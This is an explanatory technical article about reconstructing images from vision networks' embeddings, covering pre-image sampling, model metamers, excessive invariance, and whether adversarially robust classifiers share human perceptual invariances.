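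A decoder given only the four registers recovered some colour and texture but lost most of the objects and their arrangement. The robust ResNet's logits, also a compact summary of the whole image, preserved much more of the objects. The decoders differ, so the results are only loosely comparable, but the difference is consistent with the logits being used to identify objects, which the registers don't need to encode because the patch vectors can.

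## Which changes to an image a network ignores

A single reconstruction mostly shows what an embedding kept, but several different reconstructions from the same embedding can also show what it lost. If every sample from a decoder shows a brown dog on grass, but the dog faces left in some and right in others, the embedding probably records the dog's color and the grass but not which way the dog faces.

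### Sampling from a pre-image set

Write $\Phi$ for the network, $z$ for the embedding and $p(x)$ for how common an image $x$ is among real pictures. An ideal decoder draws its samples from

$$p(x \mid z) = \begin{cases} p(x)/p(z) & \text{if } \Phi(x) = z \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $p(z)$ is the total probability of all the images in the pre-image set. Take the small network from earlier sections, whose embedding is (left + right, colour), and suppose that (3, 1, 2) is three times as common as (1, 3, 2) and that no other picture gives (4, 2). Three quarters of the samples for (4, 2) should then be (3, 1, 2). In *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models*, Nash and colleagues train their decoder towards this distribution by raising the probability it gives to each training picture, given that picture's embedding.

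We can read invariances from the samples only if two conditions hold. First, the decoder has to cover the whole pre-image set. If it only ever returned (3, 1, 2) for the embedding (4, 2), the embedding would seem to record which side is brighter. Second, each sample has to re-encode to $z$. If the decoder returned both (3, 1, 2) and (5, 1, 2) for (4, 2), the embedding would seem to ignore total brightness, even though (5, 1, 2) has a different embedding, (6, 2).

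Real decoders often fail to meet the second condition. Nash and colleagues re-encoded samples from the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier and found an average distance of 0.74 from the original embedding. The best of ten samples was at 0.58, and the nearest training image was closer still, at 0.53. At the second convolutional layer, the samples were closer than the nearest training image, at 0.064 compared with 0.096. So some of the variety among the deep-layer samples comes from the decoder's failure to match the original embedding.

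Even with a perfect decoder, samples show only which combinations of changes the network ignores. The left brightness is 3 in one sample and 1 in the other, but lowering only the left brightness of (3, 1, 2) to 1 gives (1, 1, 2), which has a different embedding. The network ignores only a transfer of brightness from one side to the other. Likewise, a dog's size and position could both vary between samples even though changing either one alone would alter the embedding. Testing whether the network ignores a single change requires making only that change to the original picture and checking whether the embedding changes.

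### Mirrored dogs and sideways animals

Teterwak and colleagues published eight samples for each original image, generated from the same logits with different noise. Most differences between the samples were small changes in shape, pose, size and position. The samples often included mirror images, so a dog's body might be to the left of its face in one and to the right in another. The evidence that reconstructions do not reliably preserve the number of objects comes from comparing them with their originals, not from these samples.

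The generator did not produce upside-down pictures, but this is much weaker evidence about what the network ignores than the mirror images are. Upside-down dogs are very rare in ImageNet, so $p(x)$ is close to zero for them, and a good decoder would hardly ever draw one even if the logits were the same either way up. A mirrored dog is as plausible as the original, so whether it appears depends on the logits. Computing the logits of a photograph and of its upside-down copy would show whether they differ, without the need for a decoder.

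Changing the noise vector altered the standard ResNet's reconstructions more than the robust one's. The robust network's reconstructions also stayed much more stable when Teterwak and colleagues moved gradually from one noise vector to another. This is consistent with robust reconstructions matching their originals better, since less of a reconstruction depends on the noise when the logits contain more information about the image.

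However, many of the samples may lie outside the pre-image set. In a test on 500 pictures from 50 classes, Teterwak and colleagues passed reconstructions back through the classifier. Among pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly, only 54% of the robust network's reconstructions and 49.3% of the standard network's received the same label. Two images with the same logits must have the same label, so about half of these reconstructions differ from their originals in some way that affects the classifier's output. The samples alone can't show whether the small changes of pose and position changed the label or something less visible did.

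The 90-degree rotation test, in which sideways animals came out badly distorted, is similarly hard to interpret. If the robust network's logits did not change with orientation, the decoder would return an upright dog for a sideways one, and rotating the result back would leave the dog on its side. If the logits encoded the orientation and the decoder could use it, the dog would end up upright. The distorted animals match neither outcome, so either the classifier or the decoder may have failed. The better results for textures such as brush don't help much, because a texture usually looks equally natural at any angle.

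One way to separate the two explanations is to keep the same network and train a new decoder on the unfamiliar pictures. Bordes and colleagues did this with street-scene maps, in which flat colours mark roads, cars and so on. Their RCDM decoder, trained on ImageNet photographs, reconstructed the maps poorly from the embeddings of a network also trained only on ImageNet. A second decoder, trained on such maps but using the same network, reconstructed them almost exactly, which showed that the embeddings contained the necessary information. A decoder trained on rotated photographs could test the sideways animals in the same way, although if it also failed, the decoder might still be at fault.

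### Whether data augmentation is the cause

Teterwak and colleagues suggest that the logits may lose left-right direction and position because the classifiers were trained on randomly flipped and shifted pictures. Training on ImageNet usually involves mirroring pictures left to right but not top to bottom, which would fit the pattern in the samples. But photographers take pictures of dogs facing both ways, so the labelled photographs push a classifier towards ignoring direction even without random flips. The network's design could also matter, since many convolutional networks average over all positions before computing the class scores.

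Nash and colleagues trained three networks of different designs on the same data, affNIST, a set of handwritten digits randomly shifted, rotated and stretched on a 40-by-40-pixel canvas. The first was an ordinary small convolutional network. The second added global pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each channel, whatever its position. The third had no convolutional layers. The researchers then sampled from the final hidden layer of each network.

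The digit's position varied only in the samples from the network with global pooling. The other two networks were trained on the same shifted digits, but their embeddings still contained the position. Accuracy was 98.9% with global pooling, 98.7% without it and 95.0% for the network without convolutions. Nash and colleagues conclude that the networks without pooling must handle shifts in their final linear layer. Even the pooled network's embeddings preserved the digits' rotation, although the training digits were also rotated to many angles.

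The same decoders give an estimate of how much information the pooling removed. The information that an embedding contains about an image is

$$I(x; z) = H(x) - H(x \mid z),$$

where $H(x)$ measures the uncertainty about the image beforehand and $H(x \mid z)$ the uncertainty that remains once the embedding is known. The decoder's average log probability for new pictures gives a lower bound on this quantity, up to a constant that is the same for every network. By that measure, the ordinary convolutional network kept about 4.5 nats more than the pooled one. A nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms, and $e^{4.5}$ is about 90, so the loss is comparable to forgetting which of 90 equally likely positions the digit was in. The estimate compares two lower bounds, so it is only approximate.

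Changing the augmentation can also have a large effect. Bordes and colleagues trained a network with VICReg, a method that learns from unlabelled pictures by giving differently altered versions of the same picture similar embeddings. They altered the pictures only by cropping, without the usual changes of colour. A linear classifier on the resulting embedding reached 95% accuracy on the training pictures but only about 20% on new ones. The decoder's samples showed why, as they had the colours of the original but none of its shapes, so a guitar came back as something else in similar colours. Two crops of one photograph usually share their colours, which probably let the network match them without learning about shape.

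Augmentation can therefore greatly change what an embedding contains, but the affNIST networks show that training on altered pictures doesn't always remove information about the alteration from the last hidden layer. This result doesn't rule out the suggestion by Teterwak and colleagues, who decoded the logits, which come one layer later. A cleaner test would be to train the same ResNet with and without mirrored pictures and sample from the logits of both.

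### Self-supervised networks before and after the projector

Self-supervised networks are a harder test of the augmentation explanation because they are trained explicitly for invariance. Methods such as DINO, SimCLR and Barlow Twins do this much as VICReg does, while preventing the network from giving every picture the same embedding. The backbone, here a ResNet-50, computes an embedding of 2,048 numbers, which a small network called the projector turns into another embedding. The loss applies only to the projector's output, but engineers usually discard the projector after training because the backbone's embedding works better for other tasks.

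Bordes and colleagues trained separate diffusion decoders for backbone and projector embeddings. Samples from the backbone decoder varied little, even in an animal's pose and size. Samples from the projector decoder varied far more, and sometimes showed an animal of another class. A linear classifier was also about 10 percentage points more accurate on the backbone embeddings than on the projector embeddings.

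They also made one change at a time to the original picture and checked whether the samples changed too. The table gives the results for DINO.

| Change to the original | Do samples from the backbone follow it? | Do samples from the projector follow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Zooming in or out | Yes | Yes |
| Removing the colour | Yes | No |
| Changing the background colours | Yes | No |
| Shifting the picture vertically | No | No |

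The backbone thus keeps information about changes that training was supposed to make it ignore. A likely reason is that the loss never applies directly to the backbone's output. In the small network, the backbone could output all three numbers (left, right, colour), and the projector could add the left and right numbers together. The final output would then be invariant to mirroring, and the loss would not penalise the backbone for keeping information about which side is brighter.

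Scale is the exception, since information about it remains even in the projector, where the loss does apply. Random cropping changes an object's apparent size, so training on a change does not guarantee invariance to it here either. The missing vertical shifts may be due as much to the ResNet's averaging over positions as to augmentation.

The methods also differ. SimCLR's projector kept some information about the background. Barlow Twins' projector, whose output has 8,192 numbers, produced samples much like its backbone's but was less sensitive to colour. These findings all come from judging a few pictures by eye, with three samples per altered version in the main comparison, so small differences between methods may not be reliable.

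Bordes and colleagues checked that their samples had roughly the right embedding. For each sample, they ranked the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures by how close their embeddings were to the sample's, and recorded the original's rank. The average rank was 1.00 for DINO and Barlow Twins and 1.16 for SimCLR, so the original was nearly always the closest. It was 5.65 for a ResNet trained on labels. As Bordes and colleagues point out, supervised training places pictures of the same class near each other. A small error can therefore put another picture first.

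The supervised network's samples kept the background's colours but little of its content, and the object's appearance varied more across them than across the self-supervised backbones' samples. Teterwak and colleagues found that logits preserve backgrounds in general but lose their finer details. The two results are roughly compatible, particularly because the RCDM samples have four times as many pixels per side and so more detail to lose.

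Another kind of self-supervised network learns without hand-picked alterations. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) introduces I-JEPA, a vision transformer trained to predict the embeddings of hidden blocks of a picture from the part it receives. The researchers trained RCDM decoders on the average of its patch vectors. The samples kept the objects and their poses, while the background and fine details varied. Samples from MSN, a network trained to ignore both hand-picked alterations and missing patches, also varied in the objects' pose, scale and number.

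One would expect this if augmentation removes pose and scale, but the two networks also differ in size, patch size and training task. Averaging the patch vectors may itself have removed background details that the separate vectors still contain. A test without a decoder partly supports the augmentation explanation. On simple computer-generated scenes, a linear model predicted distances with 72.4% accuracy from I-JEPA's embedding, 53.4% from DINO's and 62.8% from that of iBOT, another network trained with augmentation. Accuracy at counting objects was nearly the same for I-JEPA (86.7%) and DINO (86.6%).

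The I-JEPA researchers applied the same method to the network's predictions. They gave the network a picture with a block missing, along with the block's position, and decoded its prediction of the missing contents. The samples showed the right part of the object in the right pose, such as the back of a bird or the top of a car, but the details varied.

### Giving the ignored part its own numbers

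In the decoders so far, the random noise has no defined relation to what the network ignores. Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020), in *Making Sense of CNNs*, compute the ignored part of each picture explicitly. They first train an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress a picture into a code $\bar z$ and restore the picture from it. The code should contain nearly everything about the picture, including what the classifier's embedding $z$ leaves out. A further network $t$ then uses $z$ to convert the code into a list of numbers $v$ for the ignored part, and can run backwards:

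$$v = t(\bar z \mid z), \qquad \bar z = t^{-1}(v \mid z).$$

This works because $t$ is an invertible network, which consists only of steps that one can undo exactly. Training adjusts $t$ to minimise, apart from a constant,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert t(\bar z \mid z) \rVert^2 - \log \left| \det \nabla t(\bar z \mid z) \right|.$$

The first term pulls $v$ towards zero. The second measures how much $t$ stretches or shrinks the space of codes, and prevents $t$ from shrinking everything to zero. The best solution gives $v$ the same normal distribution for every embedding, so $v$ contains no information about $z$. To sample, one draws $v$ from that distribution, runs $t$ backwards and decodes the result.

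In the small network, $v$ could be left − right. Combining the embedding (4, 2) with $v = 2$ gives (3, 1, 2), and combining it with $v = -2$ gives (1, 3, 2). Keeping $v = 2$ and changing the embedding to (6, 2) gives (4, 2, 2). Fixing $v$, the part the network ignores, makes it easier to see how a change in the embedding affects the image.

Rombach and colleagues add a second invertible network that turns the code into groups of numbers that represent chosen concepts. It learns a concept from pairs of pictures that share it, such as two smiling or two unsmiling faces. They can then compute how much each concept varies when $v$ changes, instead of judging by eye. The autoencoder needs training only once, and different classifiers or layers can share it, so differences between their samples don't come from using different autoencoders.

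For AlexNet on animal pictures, the samples had an FID of 26.4 at the logits, compared with 36.1 for the three-loss decoder of Dosovitskiy and Brox. FID compares groups of images in the same way as rFID, and lower is better. At the final output, the samples scored 27.4 and the decoder scored 352.6. These scores measure only realism, not whether the samples have the right embedding. The method also reveals nothing about details that the autoencoder loses.

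### Invariances that sampling misses or exaggerates

A decoder whose samples vary too little hides invariances. Nash and colleagues compare their samples with published ones from a stacked GAN, which also generates images from a classifier's last hidden layer. The GAN's samples varied much less than theirs, and less than the nearest training pictures. Its designers had already added a loss that rewards variety, to stop it from returning one image per embedding, but they had to choose its weight themselves. If all the GAN's samples show a car in the same colour, the embedding may record the colour, or the weight may have been too low.

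The opposite error is to conclude that a network ignores differences that it records. Samples from IC-GAN, a generator that takes an embedding as input, would lead to this error, because IC-GAN learns to produce both the picture with that embedding and up to 50 of its nearest neighbours. Bordes and colleagues found that its samples varied more than RCDM's and lay further from the target embedding.

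Natural-image priors also hide invariances to changes that rarely occur in real pictures, as with the small network's (4, 0, 2). Rombach and colleagues deliberately restrict their samples to likely pictures, so their method cannot show whether a network ignores an unnatural change. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) searches for images that differ from an original, either in the pixels or in a deeper representation, but leave the response of one of the network's output units unchanged. For a vision transformer, people could make much less sense of the pixel-level changes than of those at middle and high levels. The invariances a method finds therefore depend on which changes it can make.

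People may also overlook variation between samples. In the classifiers studied by Nash and colleagues, by far the largest loss of information came between the first and second convolutional layers, although the samples became visibly more varied only in later layers. They suggest that fine pixel detail contains more information than people notice, so a network can discard a lot of it without any obvious difference between the samples.

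Finally, partial invariance can look complete. The position changes found by Teterwak and colleagues were mostly small, so they are not evidence that the logits ignore large ones. A decoder may also miss a feature that the embedding records only weakly. Suppose the small network's first number were left + right + 0.01 × (left − right). The picture (3, 1, 2) would give 4.02, and its mirror image 3.98. A decoder that responded only to differences of 0.1 or more would not distinguish these values and would return both pictures, so the network would appear to ignore mirroring. But a classifier with its boundary at 4.00 would give the two pictures different labels.

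## Invariances that people do not share

Natural-image priors hide invariances to changes that real pictures rarely show, but a search without such a prior can reveal them. Researchers call the images it finds model metamers, which are inputs that differ from a given picture but match its embedding at a chosen layer. The word comes from colour vision research, where physically different mixtures of light can look identical because the eye has only three kinds of colour sensor.

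### Metamers that start from noise

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) used much the same search from random noise as Mahendran and Vedaldi, but left out the regulariser, because a prior makes the result look more natural than the network requires. In the small network from earlier sections, whose embedding is (left + right, colour), even the impossible picture (9, −5, 2) is a metamer of (3, 1, 2), because both have the embedding (4, 2).

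A metamer at one layer normally matches the original at every later layer too. But in networks with shortcut connections, information can bypass a layer, so Feather and colleagues matched activations only at layers where all the paths join.

A search can also fail to find a match, and people might then be unable to recognise the result simply because the match is poor. Feather and colleagues therefore accepted a metamer only if the network gave it the same class as the original and its embedding resembled the original's far more closely than the embeddings of two random training pictures resemble each other. The embedding had to meet this standard on each of three measures (two kinds of correlation and a signal-to-noise ratio). The matches were generally good, with correlations close to 1, and the remaining differences in quality did not predict whether people could recognise the image.

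They then asked people what the metamers showed. If the network ignores only what people ignore when they name objects, people should give each metamer the same name as its original. The test did not require the two to look identical, because people notice many changes that don't affect what an object is, and a network trained only to name objects may reasonably ignore those changes.

Participants saw each image briefly, followed by a noise pattern, and then clicked one of 16 icons to give the image's category. Twenty-two people judged metamers from five networks trained on ImageNet, and 21 people judged metamers from five more networks with larger training sets. Early-layer metamers look much like the originals, and people recognised them well. People's accuracy fell with layer depth for all ten networks and was near chance, or 1 in 16, at the last layers. The networks still classified the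 metamers as accurately as the natural pictures. Many late-layer metamers looked like noise, and people's answers to them followed no reliable pattern, so these metamers did not consistently look like some other object.

Two networks trained to recognise speech gave a similar result. Twenty people tried to identify the word in the middle of each two-second clip from a list of 793. They did much worse on metamers from late layers, which sounded like noise. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) also reports excessive invariance in networks that process graphs.

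Feather and colleagues tested several possible causes. Metamers from four self-supervised networks also became almost unrecognisable at the final layers, so training on labels was not the cause. Networks trained on ImageNet pictures with altered textures, which makes them rely more on shape, had metamers that were just as hard to recognise, so the tendency of image classifiers to rely on texture more than shape was not the cause either. Adding a total variation penalty to the search helped people recognise the metamers of a standard AlexNet, but these metamers remained much harder to recognise than natural pictures.

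These results are compatible with the recognisable pictures that Teterwak and colleagues decoded from a standard ResNet's logits, because a pre-image set can contain both the original photograph and many odd images. A photograph's logits may differ from those of most other photographs, including ones with a different background, yet match those of some noise patterns.

Starting from noise makes a noise-like result more likely, and Feather and colleagues acknowledge that their search does not sample metamers evenly. This could bias comparisons between networks, because the search may find one network's unrecognisable metamers more easily than another's. The basic finding still holds, since a single unrecognisable metamer is enough to show that a network ignores something people need to recognise the picture.

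Passing the test, however, proves little. A network that copied its input would pass, because the only metamer of a picture would be the picture itself, which people would recognise every time. The test also cannot find changes that people ignore but the network records. In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes directly. Participants saw an original and an altered picture in random order, then a third picture, and said which of the first two it matched. A program used their answers to adjust the size of the alteration until it found roughly the smallest one they could detect.

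Kamao and colleagues used a robust ResNet-50 to find directions in which to alter pictures. Each direction changed a texture statistic, which records how strongly different filters in a layer respond together. People were less sensitive to changes based on early-layer statistics than to those based on late-layer ones. The early layer therefore seems to register differences that people miss, although people recognise metamers from early layers best. They measured each change relative to how much the statistic varies between natural pictures, so the comparison between layers depends partly on that scale.

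### Invariances peculiar to one network

Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to the other networks. The others generally could not recognise metamers from the late layers of a standard ResNet-50. Across 219 layers of the visual networks, how often other networks recognised a layer's metamers correlated strongly with how often people did.

Much of what a standard network ignores is therefore specific to that network. If recognising objects required ignoring these changes, other networks trained for the same task should ignore them too.

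Individual people might also have their own invariances. The same method can't test this, because it requires access to the internal responses of the system being studied. But Feather and colleagues argue that such invariances are not inevitable in a system that recognises things, since some changes to a network's training or design greatly reduce them.

If the invariances differ from network to network, matching an input's embeddings in several networks at once should remove many of them. Suppose a second small network has the embedding (left + 2 × right, colour). The first network gives (3, 1, 2) and (1, 3, 2) the same embedding, but the second gives them (5, 2) and (7, 2). No other input matches (3, 1, 2) in both networks, so a search that must match both can only return (3, 1, 2).

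Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, tried this with groups of three or four ImageNet networks. Their search ran for 40,000 steps and switched to matching the next network every ten steps. They matched layers at 20%, 50% and 80% of each network's depth and scored a metamer by how often about 25 other networks classified it correctly. They report an average of 42% for metamers from the deepest of these layers, compared with less than 20% in most of their earlier experiments. The averages varied widely between the scoring networks.

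The benefit depended on the kind of network. Groups of convolutional networks produced recognisable late-layer metamers with or without training on adversarial examples. A group of four standard vision transformers did not, so matching more networks is not enough to make metamers recognisable. Robust transformers produced natural-looking metamers that the other networks often misclassified. Lukas and colleagues suggest that transformers preserve a picture's texture but miss finer details that other networks use. The study had no human participants, and recognition by networks may not predict recognition by people for metamers made in this way.

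### One picture with the class scores of another

A metamer that people recognise as something else shows a more serious error than one they cannot recognise. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) constructed images that people would put in one class but that had exactly the same class scores as a picture from another.

They built a classifier $F$ that loses no information. Every step is reversible, and the output contains as many numbers as the input. The first 1,000 numbers, $z_s$, are the ImageNet logits. The rest, $z_n$, are not used for classification. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, $z_n$ would have 149,528 numbers. The network's top answer was wrong for 29.5% of ImageNet test pictures, compared with 30.4% for a ResNet-18 and 24.7% for a ResNet-50, so its reversible design did not make it unusually inaccurate.

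Because the network is reversible, one can take the logits of one picture, combine them with the unused numbers $\tilde z_n$ of another, and compute the image that produces this combination:

$$x = F^{-1}(z_s, \tilde z_n)$$

The logits match exactly, without an approximate search. The small network becomes reversible if it also outputs left − right, which its classifier does not use. The input (3, 1, 2) then has the embedding (4, 2) and the unused number 2, and (1, 5, 7) has the embedding (6, 7) and the unused number −4. Combining (4, 2) with −4 gives the input (0, 4, 2), which has the same class scores as (3, 1, 2) but is brighter on the right, like (1, 5, 7). If people told the classes apart by which side was brighter, they would put (0, 4, 2) and (3, 1, 2) in different classes.

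In the ImageNet network, the combined images looked like the pictures that supplied the unused numbers. Jacobsen and colleagues could combine almost any content with any set of logits. They also found the same kind of failure in an ordinary ResNet-152 when they used a gradient search to bring the logits of one picture close to those of another, so the effect is not limited to reversible networks.

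They call this excessive invariance, and distinguish it from the sensitivity that ordinary adversarial examples exploit, where a small change alters the classifier's answer although people still see the same object. With excessive invariance, a change alters what people see but leaves the classifier's answer, or even its whole embedding, the same. A single image can illustrate both. Suppose people see a dog in an image that the network classifies as a cat. The image shows excessive sensitivity when compared with a nearby photograph of a dog that the network classifies correctly, and excessive invariance when compared with a cat photograph that has the same logits.

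A decoder can recover backgrounds from the logits of ordinary photographs, even though logits can be very uninformative about these combined images. This is probably because $z_s$ and $z_n$ are correlated in real pictures, so a decoder can learn which content usually goes with which logits. Combining $z_s$ from one picture with $z_n$ from another breaks that correlation. Jacobsen and colleagues note that their combinations would follow the distribution of real images only if $z_s$ and $z_n$ were independent.

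They also tested a network on a task where the right answer is never in doubt, telling whether a point in 100 dimensions lay on a sphere of radius 1 or radius 10. The network classified every point correctly. Yet in certain directions they could move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's answer. A second classifier, trained only on the numbers that the first did not use, did not make this mistake in those directions, so the information needed for the right answer was still in the network, but not in the part that the first classifier used.

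Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training loss, which rewards a network for predicting the label but not for using every feature that would help. If $y$ is the label and $I$ is the measure of information from the previous section, then

$$I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n \mid z_s).$$

Training increases the first term on the right. Once the logits predict the labels well, the second term is small, but $z_n$ may still contain a second copy of the information about the label. For example, if the texture of fur is enough to identify the dogs in the training set, the logits can ignore the dog's shape, which then remains in $z_n$.

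As a remedy, they train a second classifier to predict the label from $z_n$, and train the main network to make that prediction fail. They prove that if this removes all label information from $z_n$, the logits keep all the label information even for altered images. The proof assumes that altering the images does not make $z_n$ more informative about the label, and that combining $z_n$ with $z_s$ reveals no label information beyond what each contains separately.

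### How the search affects the comparison with people

The freedom in metamer searches also makes it hard to say how well a network's invariances match people's. In *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues matched the same embeddings with three kinds of search. One had no regulariser, and another had a regulariser that favoured smooth, natural-looking images. The third maximised the LPIPS distance between the result and the original, to make them look as different as possible.

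Each search started from random pixels. Nanda and colleagues defined alignment as the percentage of resulting images that looked more like the original picture than like the random starting image. They judged this with LPIPS for 100 pictures per network, averaging over four versions of LPIPS. The table gives the alignment for the last embedding before the logits in ImageNet networks.

| Network | No regulariser | Natural-looking | As different as possible |
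|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-18 | 42.0% | 46.8% | 0.3% |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 51.0% | 45.8% | 14.0% |
| Robust VGG16 | 55.5% | 55.5% | 11.0% |
| Standard ResNet-18 | 0% | 17.0% | 0% |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 0% | 16.3% | 0% |
| Standard VGG16 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The standard ResNets seem to share some invariances with people when the search uses the natural-looking regulariser, but none by this measure when it doesn't. The regulariser probably explains much of the disagreement between earlier studies, only some of which found human-like features in the late layers of standard networks. Nanda and colleagues recommend comparing networks without a regulariser, because the natural-looking one overestimates alignment and the adversarial one makes nearly every network look equally bad.

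The percentages are less reliable than the ranking. For the robust ResNet-50, the averages without a regulariser and with the natural-looking one have standard deviations of about 35 percentage points. People also judged robust networks much more favourably when the search used no regulariser. They matched the robust ResNet-50's results to the original instead of the noise 99.5% of the time, compared with 5.3% for the standard ResNet-50. In a harder test, they matched each result to one of three similar photographs and were right 97.1% of the time for the robust network.

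The people did not judge results from the other two searches. The last column is particularly uncertain, because LPIPS both guided the search and scored its results. The search may have found some images that exploit weaknesses in LPIPS without looking very different to a person. But Nanda and colleagues' examples include images from a robust network that look nothing like the original, so the low scores cannot all be errors of this kind.

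### Changing one layer while holding a response

The search in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* keeps only one number roughly fixed, the response $u$ of a single unit, such as the logit for "cup". It moves the embedding $\Phi_k$ at an earlier layer as far as possible from that of a reference image $x_0$:

$$\text{maximise } \lVert \Phi_k(x) - \Phi_k(x_0) \rVert \quad \text{and minimise } |u(x) - u(x_0)|$$

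An image generator turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a picture, and an evolutionary search changes those numbers. The search ranks each batch of pictures on both goals and bases the next batch on the results. It needs the network's responses but not its gradients, so researchers could in principle also apply it to real neurons.

The kind of change depended on which layer the search altered. In a ResNet-50, altering the pixels as much as possible mainly changed brightness and contrast. Altering a middle layer changed texture and colour, and altering a deep layer tended to change the viewpoint or produce several objects. A logit can thus tolerate changes at each of these levels, although its response stays only approximately the same. In a test on 77 logits of a robust ResNet-50, altering the pixels lowered the response by an average of 34%.

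Twenty-five people then classified the images into 12 categories. They recognised images from the robust network more easily than those from the standard one whichever layer the search altered, but the gap narrowed with depth. People did best on the robust network's images when the search had altered the pixels, and best on the standard network's images when it had altered a deep layer.

The researchers conclude that this kind of robust training doesn't make a network's high-level invariances easier for people to interpret. But if a robust network's deep embedding records the features that people see, changing it as much as possible should also make the object harder to recognise. The trend with depth may therefore partly reflect how well the deep embedding describes the image. The logit still stays roughly the same, which is a real difference from human judgement.

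These images are also not directly comparable with metamers. A metamer has to match every number in a layer, whereas here only one response has to stay similar, and the search moves as far as possible from the reference. The generator, trained on natural pictures, also supplies a strong prior. Images from the standard network lacked the fine, noise-like patterns that usually appear when researchers search for images that excite its units.

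The robust network in the human test was trained against $L_2$ perturbations, which have a limited total length. Another was trained against $L_\infty$ perturbations, which limit how far any single colour value can change. For that network, recognition by other $L_\infty$-trained networks stayed high or improved when the search altered deeper layers, but those networks may share some of its peculiarities.

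### Whether robust training makes invariances more human

Reconstructions from robust classifiers match the original images better than those from standard classifiers, which is part of the case for robust training. Experiments with metamers also support it. Feather and colleagues tested five adversarially trained visual networks, and people recognised the metamers of all five better than those of the matching standard networks. Training on random perturbations of the same size did not give the same benefit.

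Other networks also recognised the metamers of robust networks better, which suggests that adversarial training removes some of a network's peculiar invariances. If it had replaced them with equally peculiar new ones, other networks should have found the metamers just as hard to recognise. But people recognised late-layer metamers from robust networks less well than natural pictures, and having only 16 possible answers made badly distorted images easier to identify.

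More robustness does not reliably bring more human-like invariance. Across 26 visual networks, resistance to attacks and recognisability correlated at 0.73, but most of this correlation came from the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant.

Two modified versions of AlexNet resisted adversarial attacks about equally well, but people recognised the metamers of one much better than those of the other, mainly at the middle layers. The network with the more recognisable metamers smooths its signals before reducing their resolution, so that fine patterns do not turn into false coarse ones. The other begins with fixed filters modelled on the primate visual cortex and adds noise during training.

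Nanda and colleagues found a similar gap between two robust networks trained on CIFAR-10. Under adversarial attack, a VGG16 classified 48.4% of images correctly and a DenseNet-121 classified 52.9%. But people matched the VGG16's inverted images to the originals only 38.8% of the time, compared with 98.7% for the DenseNet. Across their experiments, shortcut connections, adversarial training, and self-supervised training that compares altered versions of pictures improved matching the most. Self-supervised training alone did little to make Feather and colleagues' late-layer metamers recognizable to people, so the adversarial examples were probably essential.

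Adversarial training trains a network to ignore small changes that people barely notice, but it does not directly require the network to respond to large changes that people notice. A network can therefore become robust and remain excessively invariant. This makes the benefit of adversarial training for metamers something of a side effect, which may be why it varies so much between designs.

A recent experiment on robust classifiers tested where they place the boundaries between classes, without matching any embeddings. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, made images on which two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed. They used an evolutionary search over the inputs of BigGAN, the image generator that Teterwak and colleagues had adapted. If one classifier gives class A the probability $p_1(A \mid x)$ and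 the other gives class B the probability $p_2(B \mid x)$, the search minimises

$$-\log p_1(A \mid x) - \log p_2(B \mid x).$$

The total approaches zero only if both classifiers are nearly certain of their different answers. With four classifiers and eight classes, this produced 1,008 images. Sixty people chose between the two classes, with ten people judging each image.

Each of the four classifiers agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on images designed to make it disagree with another classifier. A person's choice matched the majority answer of the other participants 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers did no better on images that all ten people put in the same class.

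Part of this result follows from the setup. The two classifiers always disagree, so a person who agrees with one must disagree with the other. The four classifiers' average agreement with people must therefore be about 50%. One classifier could still have done much better than the rest, and Reznik and colleagues estimate that a classifier that matched people's judgements would have reached about 86%. None did, so the informative result is that all four matched people's judgements about equally poorly.

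Other comparisons avoid this constraint. On images from searches that targeted two other classifiers, the four classifiers agreed with people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. Seventeen other robust classifiers, which played no part in making the images, agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The much better results on images aimed at other networks are consistent with the finding that many of a network's invariances are specific to it.

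These images are deliberately difficult, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary photographs. An embedding could also record all the relevant features while the last layer weighs them differently from a person, so a misplaced boundary does not show that the embedding ignores what people see. The experiment is still further evidence against treating robustness as a measure of human-like vision, because neither accuracy under attack nor ordinary accuracy predicted agreement with people among the 17 additional classifiers. All the classifiers were selected for their resistance to $L_\infty$ attacks, so the result may not apply to the $L_2$-trained networks that did well in Nanda and colleagues' tests.

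## Reconstructions of misclassified and attacked images

When a classifier mislabels a photograph of a dog as "cat", the image reconstructed from its logits should look like a cat if the logits encode a cat, but like the dog if they still encode the dog and the score for "cat" is only slightly higher.

The small network from earlier sections shows how a decoder can recover the correct picture from logits that give the wrong answer. Its logits are left + right + colour for class A and 3 + colour for class B. The picture (1.9, 1, 2) has logits 4.9 and 5, so if it really belongs to A, the network wrongly answers B. A decoder can still find the correct colour, 2, by subtracting 3 from the logit for B, and the correct total brightness, 2.9, by subtracting the colour from the logit for A. A decoder that received only the answer "B" could do no better than return a typical member of B.

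### Misclassified ImageNet pictures

Teterwak and colleagues reconstructed ImageNet test images that their robust ResNet-152 had misclassified, and were surprised that the reconstructions were faithful to the originals. They also judged further reconstructions from both the robust and the standard network to be of high quality, and saw no difference in fidelity between misclassified and correctly classified images. They infer that the errors come from badly placed decision boundaries, not from the embedding.

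They made this judgement by eye. The four participants in their experiment compared decoders and classifiers; they did not compare correctly classified pictures with misclassified ones. The paper gives a single average LPIPS distance for each classifier, with no separate figures for the two groups. The examples rule out a complete change of class in the pictures shown, but a moderate loss of fidelity could easily have gone unnoticed.

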